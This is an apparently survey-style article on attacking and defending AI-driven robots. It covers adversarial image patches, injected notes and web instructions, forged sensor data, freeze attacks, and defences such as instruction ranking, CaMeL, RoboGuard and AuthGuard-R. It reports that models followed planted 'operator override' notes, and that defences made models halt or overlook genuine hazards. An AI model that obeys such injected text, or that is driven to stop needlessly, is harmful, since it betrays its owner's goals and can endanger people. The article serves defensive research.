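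| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

A real robot arm running π0.5 completed 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both the patch and the defence. Only 3 of those 6 were certified. The gain of two trials could easily be due to chance.

A certificate guarantees that the movement is close to one chosen with the patch hidden, but the latter may itself be wrong, especially if the squares also hide the object. Lu and colleagues set the tolerance from attack-free runs, and at that setting the check may reject up to half of them. With a looser tolerance, the check would reject fewer runs, but a certificate would guarantee less about each movement.

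The guarantee also lapses if the patch looks too large. A patch that is 30 pixels wide from a metre away is about 60 pixels wide from half a metre, so a moving robot could leave the protected range by approaching it. The proof does not cover light or blur that affects the whole picture. Running the model repeatedly also takes a lot of computation. With 64 mask positions, one of the arrangements the team examined, each decision takes at least 66 runs and could take more than 4,000.

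### Training the model to resist patches

Robust training adds no work while the robot is operating. Xu's team, who designed EDPA, used its patches to retrain the part of OpenVLA that encodes images. If $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $v$ a clean image and $v \oplus \delta$ the same image with a patch, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v) - E_0(v)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E(v \oplus \delta) - E_0(v)\rVert^2.$$

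The first term preserves the encoding of clean images. The second makes a patched image produce nearly the same encoding as the clean one. Training uses patches from every stage of their development and regularly starts a new patch, so that the encoder doesn't learn to ignore only one pattern.

The table shows OpenVLA's failure rates, averaged over the four simulated suites. The retraining did not use the UADA and UPA patches, which come from Taowen Wang's group.

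| Condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |

Retraining almost removed the effect of random noise and only slightly reduced performance on clean images. It also helped against patches that weren't used in retraining, but the robot still failed most trials under all three attacks. On the Long tasks, EDPA caused failures in 91.2 per cent of trials after retraining.

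Yin and Zhang then attacked the retrained model with their own patch, which draws the model's attention away from the gripper and the target object. The model failed in 96.6 per cent of trials. Some of their other figures for the EDPA defence don't match the original paper. In the Object suite, for example, they report a 99.8 per cent failure rate under EDPA, but Xu and colleagues report 58.6 per cent. Another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact figures.

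Yin and Zhang's own defence trains the model to attend to the same parts of an image with or without a patch, and to shift its attention the same way during the task. When they redesigned their patch with full access to the retrained encoder, OpenVLA failed 25.9 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 23.3 per cent without a patch. On a real robot arm, across five tasks with 100 trials each, the defence raised success under the patch from 23.0 to 67.4 per cent.

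That is the largest real-arm test of these defences, and the attackers in it knew the defence. But the same two researchers designed both the patch and the defence, and the arm tests did not measure how the retrained model performed without a patch. Outside attackers matter because, in the EDPA results, a defence that helped against three known patches did little against the next one. Training on images disturbed by light or interference, as in *Phantom Menace*, could also fail against new attacks.

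### Why a sign or a document gets through

Most of these defences test whether the robot's record of the scene is accurate, and the note on the fridge passes that test. The note is a real object, it shifts correctly in the image when the camera moves, and the robot's arm appears where its joints put it. In the Wuhan survey, Liu and colleagues recommend more robust perception to deal with corrupted signals. For a sign that the robot reads correctly, they recommend recording where the words came from and controlling what they may change. Even if the words are harmless, they should not override the user's goal.

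Masking could be a partial exception. CertVLA's proof doesn't depend on what a patch shows, so if a small note changed the robot's movements, the software might use a movement chosen with the note masked. It could also mask a genuine warning about wet paint, because the method doesn't distinguish useful signs from hostile ones. The experiments covered patches and textures, not written orders.

A poisoned document doesn't pass through the robot's sensors. If the planner reads an instruction on a page to throw the medicine away and passes that step to the VLA, the camera will still show the right box and the joint sensors will still give the arm's correct position as it moves to the bin.

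## Which defences limit what words can make a robot do?

Suppose a delivery robot receives the message "Leave the parcel with the neighbour at number 14." The robot should comply if the customer sent it, but not if a passer-by says it aloud, because the passer-by may live at number 14. The wording is identical, so a filter that looks for malicious text can't distinguish the two cases. Liu and colleagues therefore separate whether a sentence is malicious from whether its source has the authority to change what the robot does.

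Training and filters lower the chance that a model obeys a stranger's words. Other designs limit the damage when it does.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by the role of the message that carries them. System messages rank highest, followed by the developer's messages, the user's, and the results of tools such as web searches. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a rule about permitted responses. Let $R_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $L_k$ the set that the instructions of role $k$ allow, counting down from the highest role. The responses that remain after role $k$ are

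$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap L_k, \quad \text{or simply } R_{k-1} \text{ when the two sets have nothing in common.}$$

A lower-ranked instruction counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the owner tells the kitchen robot to keep the medicine and a web page contains an instruction to bin it, the robot can't do both, so it ignores the page. But if the owner only asked how to store the medicine, an instruction on the page to unlock the front door doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. To pass OpenAI's injection tests, a model must ignore such an instruction too, although the rule alone doesn't require it.

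Researchers retrained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple tasks that required it to follow a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. Another model wrote, tested and revised messages with less authority than the rule to try to make GPT-5-Mini break it, and a short program checked each response. Then 127 paid workers attacked the models by hand, refining their attempts. They succeeded in 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the retrained one. When the retrained model also checked its own responses in a separate step, the rate fell to 7.1 per cent.

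The workers' tasks were the same kinds as those in training, which favoured the retrained model. Training made attacks harder to find but did not rule them out, and an automated attacker that learned from its own results succeeded more and more often against the retrained model.

The ranking is harder to apply to robots because it depends on which message carries the words. If the robot's software sends camera images in the same message as the owner's command, the note on the fridge gets the same rank as the command. OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge in *GPT-Red* (2026) that their automated attacker has had less training in settings that combine text with other kinds of input, which are the settings robots work in.

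### Filters, and attackers who adapt to them

Developers can also use spotlighting, which puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark for software agents. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. When a search program rewrote the attacks in response to failures, they succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. The paper tested 12 published defences in all, including some against jailbreaks. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them.

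A filter also has to leave the useful text in place. *MINE* (2026) compares filters on questions about short documents. The attacker knew how the paper's own filter worked and planted text on the document's topic in two places. Two older defences, INDIRECT-PIA and MELON, kept attack success low by discarding the document, so the model answered only 6.2 and 9.8 per cent of questions correctly. The paper's own filter kept accuracy at 85.5 per cent and attack success at 4.8 per cent. With longer documents, its accuracy fell to 65.1 per cent and attack success rose to 23.2 per cent.

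In *MINE*, two defences that only added reminders or instructions to the prompt let through 61.1 and 80.1 per cent of the attacks on short documents. But in *INFUSE*, stronger instructions were the most effective single defence, although their effect on ordinary tasks varied between models. The results may differ because *INFUSE* used a set of 56 attack scenarios, while the *MINE* attacker wrote text to get past a filter. *INFUSE* also found that safety classifiers designed for chat worked poorly on text planted in an agent's surroundings.

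In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported a harder test from Google DeepMind. The attacker had to make a model take a harmless but unrelated action, such as logging someone's blood pressure after booking a tutoring session. Because the action is harmless, the model can resist only by noticing that the instruction came from a tool result and not from the user. Robots face a similar problem, because actions such as opening a drawer are usually harmless too.

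Sixteen AI agents, all running on Gemini 4 Argon, wrote the injected text and shared notes on what worked. They had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios.

| Model under attack | Attack success within 150 tries | Attack success within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
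| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

When weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, Argon resisted all or nearly all of them within 150 tries. A low rate can therefore reflect a weak attacker as well as a strong defence. The researchers switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, so Google's products may do better than the results in the table. An attacker needs access to the same model to practise on, which is easy if anyone can download it. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on model training alone.

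### Three defences against a printed note

In an August 2026 experiment, Samarakoon and colleagues tested simple defences against notes in a robot's view. They took photographs from above of a real workspace containing a robot arm, plastic fruit and vegetables, and red, green and blue baskets. A printed note lay on the table below the baskets. Fruit belonged in the blue basket. Three models each received a photograph and a command, then chose an object and a basket. The arm never moved, so the experiment tested only the models' plans.

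The researchers tested three models using 20 hostile notes and one neutral note, three arrangements of the table and three wordings of the command. They ran each combination ten times on each model, for a total of $3 \times 21 \times 3 \times 3 \times 10 = 5{,}670$ trials. They set the models to choose their most probable answer, so the repeats added little information. Each model's overall rate is based on 180 different combinations of hostile note, arrangement and command.

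Attacks succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-32B. The neutral note never produced an attacker's outcome, and neither did notes that looked like ordinary labels. The most effective note, worded as an override from the operator, succeeded 80 per cent of the time on average across the three models. A plain prohibition on using the blue basket succeeded 67 per cent of the time.

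More detailed commands were not always a better defence. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule never worked when the user's command stated no rule, but when it stated one, they succeeded in 20 per cent of trials on GPT-4o, 38 per cent on Gemini and 6 per cent on Qwen. Samarakoon's team suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

The models' explanations mentioned the note in 99.9 per cent of successful attacks. The overall rate for each model is close to

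$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \cdot P(\text{obey} \mid \text{mention}).$$

GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35.1 per cent of cases and obeyed it in 76.7 per cent of those, or about 27 per cent overall. Gemini mentioned the note more often (52.1 per cent) but obeyed it less often when it did (56.4 per cent). Qwen's figures were lower on both counts, at 24.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers identified mentions by searching for key words, and a model may read a note without mentioning it.

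They then tried three defences. One was a warning in the prompt to ignore any text in the scene. Another was a second check, in which the same model looked at the photograph again in a separate call and corrected the plan if it didn't match the command. The third was text masking, in which software found text in the photograph and covered it with a plain colour. The table shows attack success.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
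|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning worked almost perfectly on Gemini but less well on GPT-4o. When the command stated the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes in every run, including the prohibition on the blue basket. The second check's weakness is that the checker sees the same note as the planner. Its remaining failures mostly involved notes that claimed to come from an authority or to concern safety.

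None of the defences reduced success at the sorting task when the note was neutral, but the robot could identify every basket by colour, so it never needed to read. Samarakoon's team warn that the defences could interfere with tasks that depend on shelf labels, food packaging or medicine labels, but they did not measure this effect. A kitchen robot might be unable to tell two similar medicine boxes apart if all text were masked.

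The attackers also never rewrote their notes to get around a defence. The results from Nasr's team suggest that the warning prompt, at least, would do worse against an attacker who did. An attacker could defeat masking only with writing that the planning model can read but the text detector misses.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how CaMeL divides the work. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and tags each value with its source.

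If the owner asks the kitchen robot to look up how to store the medicine and put it away, the plan might be:

```
page  = search("how to store this medicine")
place = read(page, "storage place")
put("medicine", place)
```

The quarantined model carries out the `read` step. An instruction on the page to unlock the front door has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The page can still change the value of `place` from "fridge" to "bin". To prevent that, CaMeL checks a policy before each tool call. The policy could require any place taken from a web page to be on the owner's list of storage places.

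*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. That result is weaker evidence for CaMeL than it once was, because leading models now resist the benchmark's fixed attacks without an added defence. A better argument is that the interpreter already has the program it will run, so an attacker can't add a step by rewording the attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that developers can also use CaMeL with models they can't inspect or retrain.

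A plan written in advance suits a robot less well than an office assistant, because the robot has to react to what it finds. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) addresses a similar problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes out the possible branches beforehand, and another model's report of what is on the screen determines which one the program takes. An attacker can't add a branch but can choose between them with a false visual cue, such as a fake button. The paper adds redundant checks to make this harder. Similarly, a delivery robot's plan might be to take the lift, or the outdoor ramp if the lift is broken. A false "Out of order" notice would then send it outside.

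Some other designs let the model keep planning as it reads, but reduce what it may do. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes lowering a model's privileges to those of the source whenever the model reads untrusted data. *SPA* (2026) describes a related system called FIDES, which gives everything in the planner's context one combined label and checks each tool call against that label. A robot on a public street would lose most of its privileges as soon as its camera captured a poster. Tagging each value separately avoids this, but it requires a plan made of separate values, which a VLA that turns images directly into movements does not have.

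### What each source may change

Liu and colleagues recommend labelling every item of information a robot uses with its source, time, level of authority and permitted range of influence. They give three rules as examples. Text in the surroundings may inform the robot's understanding of the scene but not override the user's goal. A retrieved document may supply knowledge but not trigger a movement. A robot should independently verify another robot's claim before changing a shared account of the world.

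The table applies these principles to a delivery robot. The details are illustrative.

| Source | May change | May not change |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, through a signed-in account | Destination, recipient, route, cancellation | Speed limits and safe distances around people |
| Street sign | Speed, waiting, paths to avoid | Destination, recipient |
| Passer-by | Slowing down, stopping for a limited time | Destination, route, the lock on the parcel compartment |
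| Web page | Facts in a fixed form, such as opening hours | Any step in the plan |
| Another robot | Which places need checking, such as a reportedly blocked path | The shared map, until another source confirms the claim |

The rules have to survive when the planner combines information. Let $A(s)$ be the set of things that source $s$ may change, and $S(v)$ the set of sources that influenced a value $v$. A cautious rule lets the value change only what all of those sources may change:

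$$A(v) = \bigcap_{s \in S(v)} A(s).$$

Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the customer has moved to number 14. The planner combines this with the owner's order and produces a new address. The owner may change the destination but the passer-by may not, so the software rejects the new address. The original address remains valid because it came only from the owner, and the robot can ask the customer through the app. Without the tags, the new address would look like the planner's own decision.

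The rule also blocks useful information. Even if the passer-by is the customer's daughter and the move is real, the robot has to wait for confirmation. It can delay a delivery based on correct opening hours from a web page, but it can't use a better entrance described there unless the owner has allowed for that in advance.

### Must a robot know who is speaking?

Rules based on the source of a command work only if the robot can identify that source. The software can require the owner to log in and can digitally sign each command, with a counter to prevent replay. A voice is weaker evidence, because an attacker can record or synthesise it. A road authority could publish closures in a digitally signed map or print a digitally signed code on each road sign. Someone could copy that code onto another sign, so it would have to include the location where it applies and an expiry time.

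Burbano and colleagues object that authentication presumes a closed group of trusted people, which a public street or a disaster zone doesn't have. They cite videos of self-driving cars struggling to understand road workers who direct traffic with signs. A worker who arrived an hour ago to fix a burst pipe may have no digital credentials that the car recognises. Burbano's team argue that a robot must instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission.

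One defence is to let strangers slow or stop a robot but not redirect it. The road worker can then stop the robot without credentials, but an attacker with a sign can't send it to another address. This is a reasonable default for a slow delivery robot, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a collision. It also limits the harm when the model misjudges a sign. By contrast, in the three-call defence that Chang and colleagues designed for trust-boundary confusion, once the model judges a sign helpful, the planner follows the sign and no longer sees the user's instruction. A forged sign that passed that check would have far more influence over the robot than one that could only slow or stop it.

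But a prohibition can also redirect a robot. In the note experiment, the models had to answer with one of three baskets, so a model that obeyed the prohibition on the blue basket had to choose one of the other two. On the street, an attacker could close two of three paths with false signs and leave the robot only the one where an accomplice is waiting. To prevent this, the robot's software would have to treat a stranger's prohibition as a reason to wait or ask the owner, at least when the alternative route is unusual.

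The road worker may also need the robot to move, not just stop. If it is blocking a fire engine, someone must be able to move it. A remote operator could look through the camera and approve a short move, but this takes time and a working connection. Someone could also abuse the permission to stop robots, for example to halt a whole fleet.

### When an authorised source's signal is forged

Provenance rules determine what a source may change, but they don't show that the source's information is true or that its signal is genuine. If an attacker uses ultrasound to inject a command into the robot's microphone, the software may label it as the owner's speech. The command then has every permission the rules give the owner's voice. A stolen password likewise gives an attacker the owner's permissions in the app.

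False sensor data can also affect a robot without violating its permissions. Any sensible set of permissions lets the lidar stop the robot, so an attacker who creates a false obstacle needs no additional permission.

Training a model to rank some instructions above others can help the attacker. In Dorzhiev's simulation, the robot's software put its description of nearby obstacles in the system prompt, the highest-ranked part of the context, so the forged range data outranked the user's command. Liu and colleagues warn that a robot which rejects malicious prompts but trusts a forged account of the world "remains insecure".

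Before making a change with serious consequences, the software can ask for confirmation through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control. A spoken order to deliver the parcel elsewhere could take effect only after the customer approves it in the app. Someone with an ultrasound device would then also need the customer's phone or password. A moving robot can't ask for approval every time its lidar reports an obstacle, so for sensor data it has to rely on checks such as comparing the lidar with a camera.

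## Can a check on the robot's actions stop both kinds of attack?

To make a robot do physical harm, an attacker has to change how it moves or keep it from moving. Defenders can therefore place a check just before the motors. Such a check doesn't depend on whether a bad plan came from a patch, a laser, a note or a web page. Liu and colleagues point out that it can still block a dangerous action after every earlier defence has failed, whichever model the robot uses.

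The check needs a standard for what counts as a bad action. The check can compare the plan with written safety rules, keep each movement within physical limits, or verify that the owner authorised the errand.

### Checking a plan against written rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a planner's output before the robot carries it out. The designer writes general rules in advance, such as not harming anyone. A language model that never sees the user's messages then applies these rules to the robot's current map of regions and objects. For example, if the map shows a person in a corridor, the model can add a constraint against driving into that person.

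The model writes the constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. Ordinary software checks the plan against these constraints and replaces it if it breaks one. No wording in a prompt can change this check, and Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints. The plan can still be unsafe if the constraints are wrong.

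The team tested RoboGuard on a GPT-4o planner with seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, and ran 210 simulated trials of each attack. RoboPAIR is the automated jailbreak program described earlier.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
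| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard from outside | not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, adapting with access to the map and constraints | not applicable | 5.2% |

The robot still completed every safe task. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut the success rate of RoboPAIR's prompts from 100 per cent to zero. That test used 35 harmful prompts, so the true success rate with RoboGuard could be as high as about 8 per cent.

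In all these attacks the harmful request came from the user. The results should largely apply to requests for the same behaviour in a note or web page, because RoboGuard checks the plan and the map regardless of where the request came from. Its remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints. In some trials, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

### Limits on position, speed and force

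RoboGuard needs a readable plan, which a VLA may not produce. Software can still check the VLA's movement commands. A common method uses a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which measures how far the robot's state $x$ is from danger. It could be the distance between the gripper and a glass bottle, minus a safety margin. The filter then chooses the command $u$ closest to the one the model asked for, $u_{\text{VLA}}$, that doesn't approach the danger too fast:

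$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a gripper 10 cm outside the margin can approach at up to 20 cm per second, and one 1 cm outside can approach at only 2 cm per second. The gripper can move sideways past the bottle freely, because that doesn't reduce $h$.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a filter to π0.5. A VLM identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and other software locates it with cameras and depth sensors. The team report that, over 1,600 simulated benchmark runs, obstacle avoidance improved by more than 50 per cent and task success by nearly 10 per cent. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies a similar limit to a series of planned movements at once, and describes a real arm that went around a fragile bottle to finish its task.

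The filter also needs the obstacle's current position. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, observe that VLMs are too slow to consult at every step, so existing filters identify obstacles only at the start of a task. Their own filter, KNOWS, uses the VLA's attention to identify the object the arm is reaching for, treats everything else as an obstacle, and updates all positions at every step. They compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The table shows their results averaged over four simulated suites.

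| Filter | Collisions, still obstacle | Collisions, moving obstacle | Task done without collision, still | Task done without collision, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 16% | 21% |
| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 71% | 59% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% | 57% | 56% |

With a moving obstacle, the fixed filter was almost useless. KNOWS did much better, but the robot still hit something in more than a quarter of runs. KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could hit an obstacle.

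Enforcing limits on speed and force takes less information. Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. It lists limits for force, pressure and energy based on the human body. The energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so halving its speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. A motor controller can enforce a fixed speed limit using only the joint sensors, which a patch in front of the camera can't affect. The limit makes a collision less harmful whatever caused it, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions that a slow arm can still carry out, such as putting medicine in the bin.

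### When the check relies on the same false data

A check on position can fail if the robot is wrong about its surroundings. Hu and colleagues prove that their filter prevents collisions between the gripper and the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the system has identified the obstacle correctly and knows its full extent. Ravichandran and colleagues likewise warn that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail. In one of their demonstrations, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that stopped the robot from driving into them. If an attacker had hidden that person from the sensors, RoboGuard would have lacked the information to add the constraint.

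Suppose an attack misleads the planner in 10 per cent of runs, and the check normally misses 10 per cent of bad movements. If the two fail independently, a bad movement gets through in 1 per cent of runs. If both rely on the same false reading, bad movements could get through in as many as 10 per cent of runs, the same as with no check.

A check can share the planner's weaknesses in less obvious ways. KNOWS uses the VLA's attention to identify which object the arm is reaching for, and Yin and Zhang's patches work by disturbing that attention. A patch that drew attention to the wrong object might make KNOWS stop treating that object as an obstacle. KNOWS partly guards against this by treating every object as an obstacle when no object clearly holds the model's attention. Park and colleagues tested KNOWS against moving obstacles but not against patches.

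*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) presents a navigation filter that needs only ordinary camera images. The filter reduced collisions in simulation and on a real robot, and it is easy to install because it requires no map. But if the planner uses the same camera, one attack on that camera could mislead both the planner and the filter.

A language model that judges another model's plan has the same weakness if it receives the same account of the scene. The second check against printed notes is an example. A check therefore needs at least one source of information that the attacker hasn't reached, such as readings from the robot's joints or a second kind of sensor that can expose a false image.

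### A harmful errand made of safe movements

A robot can throw away the medicine without moving too fast, hitting anything or entering a forbidden area. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, call this kind of attack safety-compliant mission hijacking. In their example, a hospital robot taking a medicine package to Nurse Station 101 sees a printed notice saying that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The new route is safe, but nobody with authority over the delivery has approved it.

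The AuthGuard-R system separates approval of an errand from checks on its safety. Before the robot sets off, software turns the request into a list of permitted actions, objects, places and numerical limits, with an expiry time. The operator confirms the list and signs it digitally. The planner can propose any action, but the robot carries it out only if it fits the signed list and passes an independent safety check. Text captured by the camera can't change the list, in keeping with the rules on sources in the previous section.

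To show that a safety check isn't enough, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorised actions that broke no safety rule. The safety check alone accepted all 11, while the combined system rejected them and accepted seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 trials in which they injected false instructions into the input of two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of its 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions.

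The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers counted a model as hijacked when its proposed action changed a protected item on the list, and AuthGuard-R looks for exactly those changes. The result shows that the software worked as intended whichever model was planning, but no robot moved in the tests.

An early version also accepted a return to base that it should have refused, because the signed list didn't require the battery to be low. Such a list could be hard to write for a household robot. For a request to tidy the kitchen, it would have to permit many objects and destinations, including the bin.

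The kitchen errand, in which the robot has to fetch the medicine and throw out a spoiled carton, shows how the checks differ. The entries below are judgements based on how each check works.

| Check | Sticker makes the medicine look like the carton | Note or web page says to bin the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and force limits | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Collision filter | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
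| Plan check against safety rules | Doesn't stop it, because the map shows a carton | Stops it only if a rule protects medicine |
| Approval against the signed errand | Doesn't stop it, because the owner approved binning the carton | Stops it |

Approval can therefore limit the effect of injected instructions on a robot even when the planner obeys them. It can't correct a false observation that makes the wrong action look like the approved one. Chepuri and Srivastava give a similar example, in which the robot's positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103. AuthGuard-R would approve an action meant for Room 101, and the robot would perform it in Room 103.

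### Attacks that keep a robot stopped

Most of these checks treat stopping as the safe choice. KNOWS triggers an emergency stop if it can't find a safe movement, and AuthGuard-R rejects an action when information is missing. An attacker who only wants to disable the robot can exploit this by causing those conditions.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* measures how easily false spoken alerts halt a robot. Four models chose actions for a simulated household robot based on a picture and a transcript of nearby speech. With no defence, the five most effective alerts made them halt in 67.6 per cent of trials on average. Telling the models to distrust all audio cut this to 11.7 per cent, but each model then responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards.

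The instruction also changed how the attack disrupted the robot. Qwen3-VL-32B halted in only 10 per cent of trials, but in another 88 per cent it used its turn to acknowledge the alert instead of continuing its task. Some of this also occurred without an attack, and by the paper's estimate the alerts added 31.5 percentage points to the disruption rate.

A check for dangerous actions doesn't help here, because it allows the robot to stop. The alerts worked less often when they described something the camera could confirm or rule out, so giving the robot more ways to verify a warning might help. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model and leaving safety stops to separate software or hardware, but they did not test these measures.

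*FreezeVLA* (Xin Wang, Jie Li and colleagues, 2025) produced the same outcome with a false observation. The researchers slightly altered camera images to make a VLA stop issuing movements, whatever the user asked. On images from the LIBERO benchmark, the attack succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time against OpenVLA, 73.3 per cent against SpatialVLA and 59.8 per cent against π0. Random noise froze OpenVLA 8.3 per cent of the time and never froze the other two. The researchers had full access to each model and altered the images digitally, so the results don't show that a printed pattern would work.

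A frozen robot may be harder to notice than an erratic one. Xin Wang's group point out that it looks like a robot on standby or one that has finished its task, so a monitor that checks for dangerous movements may miss it. Freezing also helps the attack last, because a motionless robot's camera keeps capturing the same image. When a patch makes an arm swing the wrong way, the camera's view may change and the patch may stop working. A monitor that also measured progress on the task would be more likely to detect a frozen robot.

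Stopping can be dangerous. Xin Wang's group cite a robot that halts during surgery and a vehicle that causes a collision by braking suddenly. A delivery robot could stop halfway across a road, and an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a short list of emergency actions approved in advance, including stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. The robot still has to choose the right action, possibly using the sensor data that the attacker has corrupted.

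### Fast limits and slow judgement

The arm in the KNOWS experiments received a command 20 times a second, which left 50 milliseconds for each check. KNOWS took 49 milliseconds on average, using a workstation with two powerful graphics processors. Finding the objects in the image took 19 milliseconds, and calculating the safe movement took 11. Reading the VLA's attention took less than one, because the model had already computed it. The average leaves almost no room for a slow step, and a robot with a smaller computer would probably have to check less often.

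A large model can't keep up with that pace. If a VLM took a hypothetical two seconds to judge a scene, the arm would receive 40 commands before the answer came. The moving obstacles in Park and colleagues' tests crossed the workspace in 1.5 seconds. But a fast geometric filter can't replace the large model, because it can't determine whether a box contains medicine.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest layers of checks that run at different speeds. Fast limits on distance and movement apply to every command, while a large model reviews the meaning of the plan less often, unless something looks unusual and prompts an earlier review. Approval of the errand fits between these two layers. AuthGuard-R can verify the signature once at the start and then mostly compare names, places and numbers for each new action, which takes little computation.

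Layering checks leaves a gap between reviews. If an attack changes the robot's goal just after the large model approves the plan, the fast limits will prevent some collisions but won't detect the new goal. A developer can narrow the gap by requiring another review before any step that is hard to undo, such as releasing an object over a bin. The robot can usually wait a few seconds at that point, but not when someone steps into its path.

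### Why so many defences sit at the end of the chain

Research on defences has focused on these late checks. Liu and colleagues collected 61 records of defences, in addition to the 58 records of attacks described earlier. A record can again count in more than one row.

| Part of the robot | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill calls and actions | 29 | 46 |
| Raw sensor signals | 29 | 20 |
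| Signs and other meaningful content in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Middleware, network, cloud | 6 | 2 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |

Focusing on actions, as the 46 records do, is a reasonable engineering choice, because a developer who can't fully trust the model will want to check its commands before they reach the motors. Liu and colleagues warn that such a check may assess whether an action is dangerous now but miss a poisoned memory or a forged account of the room. Relying on this check alone can also cause more unnecessary stops.

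Like the attack counts, the defence counts don't measure risk. Liu and colleagues say there are many papers on sensors and actions partly because VLAs are popular and partly because researchers can easily build numerical benchmarks for images and movements. Cloud services have few records but may be very important in commercial robots. The counts also don't show how well a robot is protected. A filter that prevents some collisions and a system that verifies every errand each count as one record, and five good defences against signs could protect a robot better than 46 that all depend on the same camera.

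## How should attacks and defences be tested?

An attack success rate (ASR) of 64 per cent isn't necessarily worse than one of 39 per cent, because the two may count different events. One team counts a changed sentence in a model's answer, another a failed task and another a collision. A ranking of these rates therefore mostly reflects how each team defined success.

*VLA-RISK*, a benchmark submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, shows how much the definition matters. Its designers either laid misleading words over the camera image or changed the user's instruction into something impossible. They report average success rates of 38.91 per cent for the image attacks and 63.99 per cent for the instruction attacks, and conclude that instruction attacks do more damage. But they used opposite formulas. If $R_0$ is the robot's normal success rate and $R_1$ its rate under attack,

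$$\text{ASR}_{\text{image}} = \frac{R_0 - R_1}{R_0}, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{R_1}{R_0}.$$

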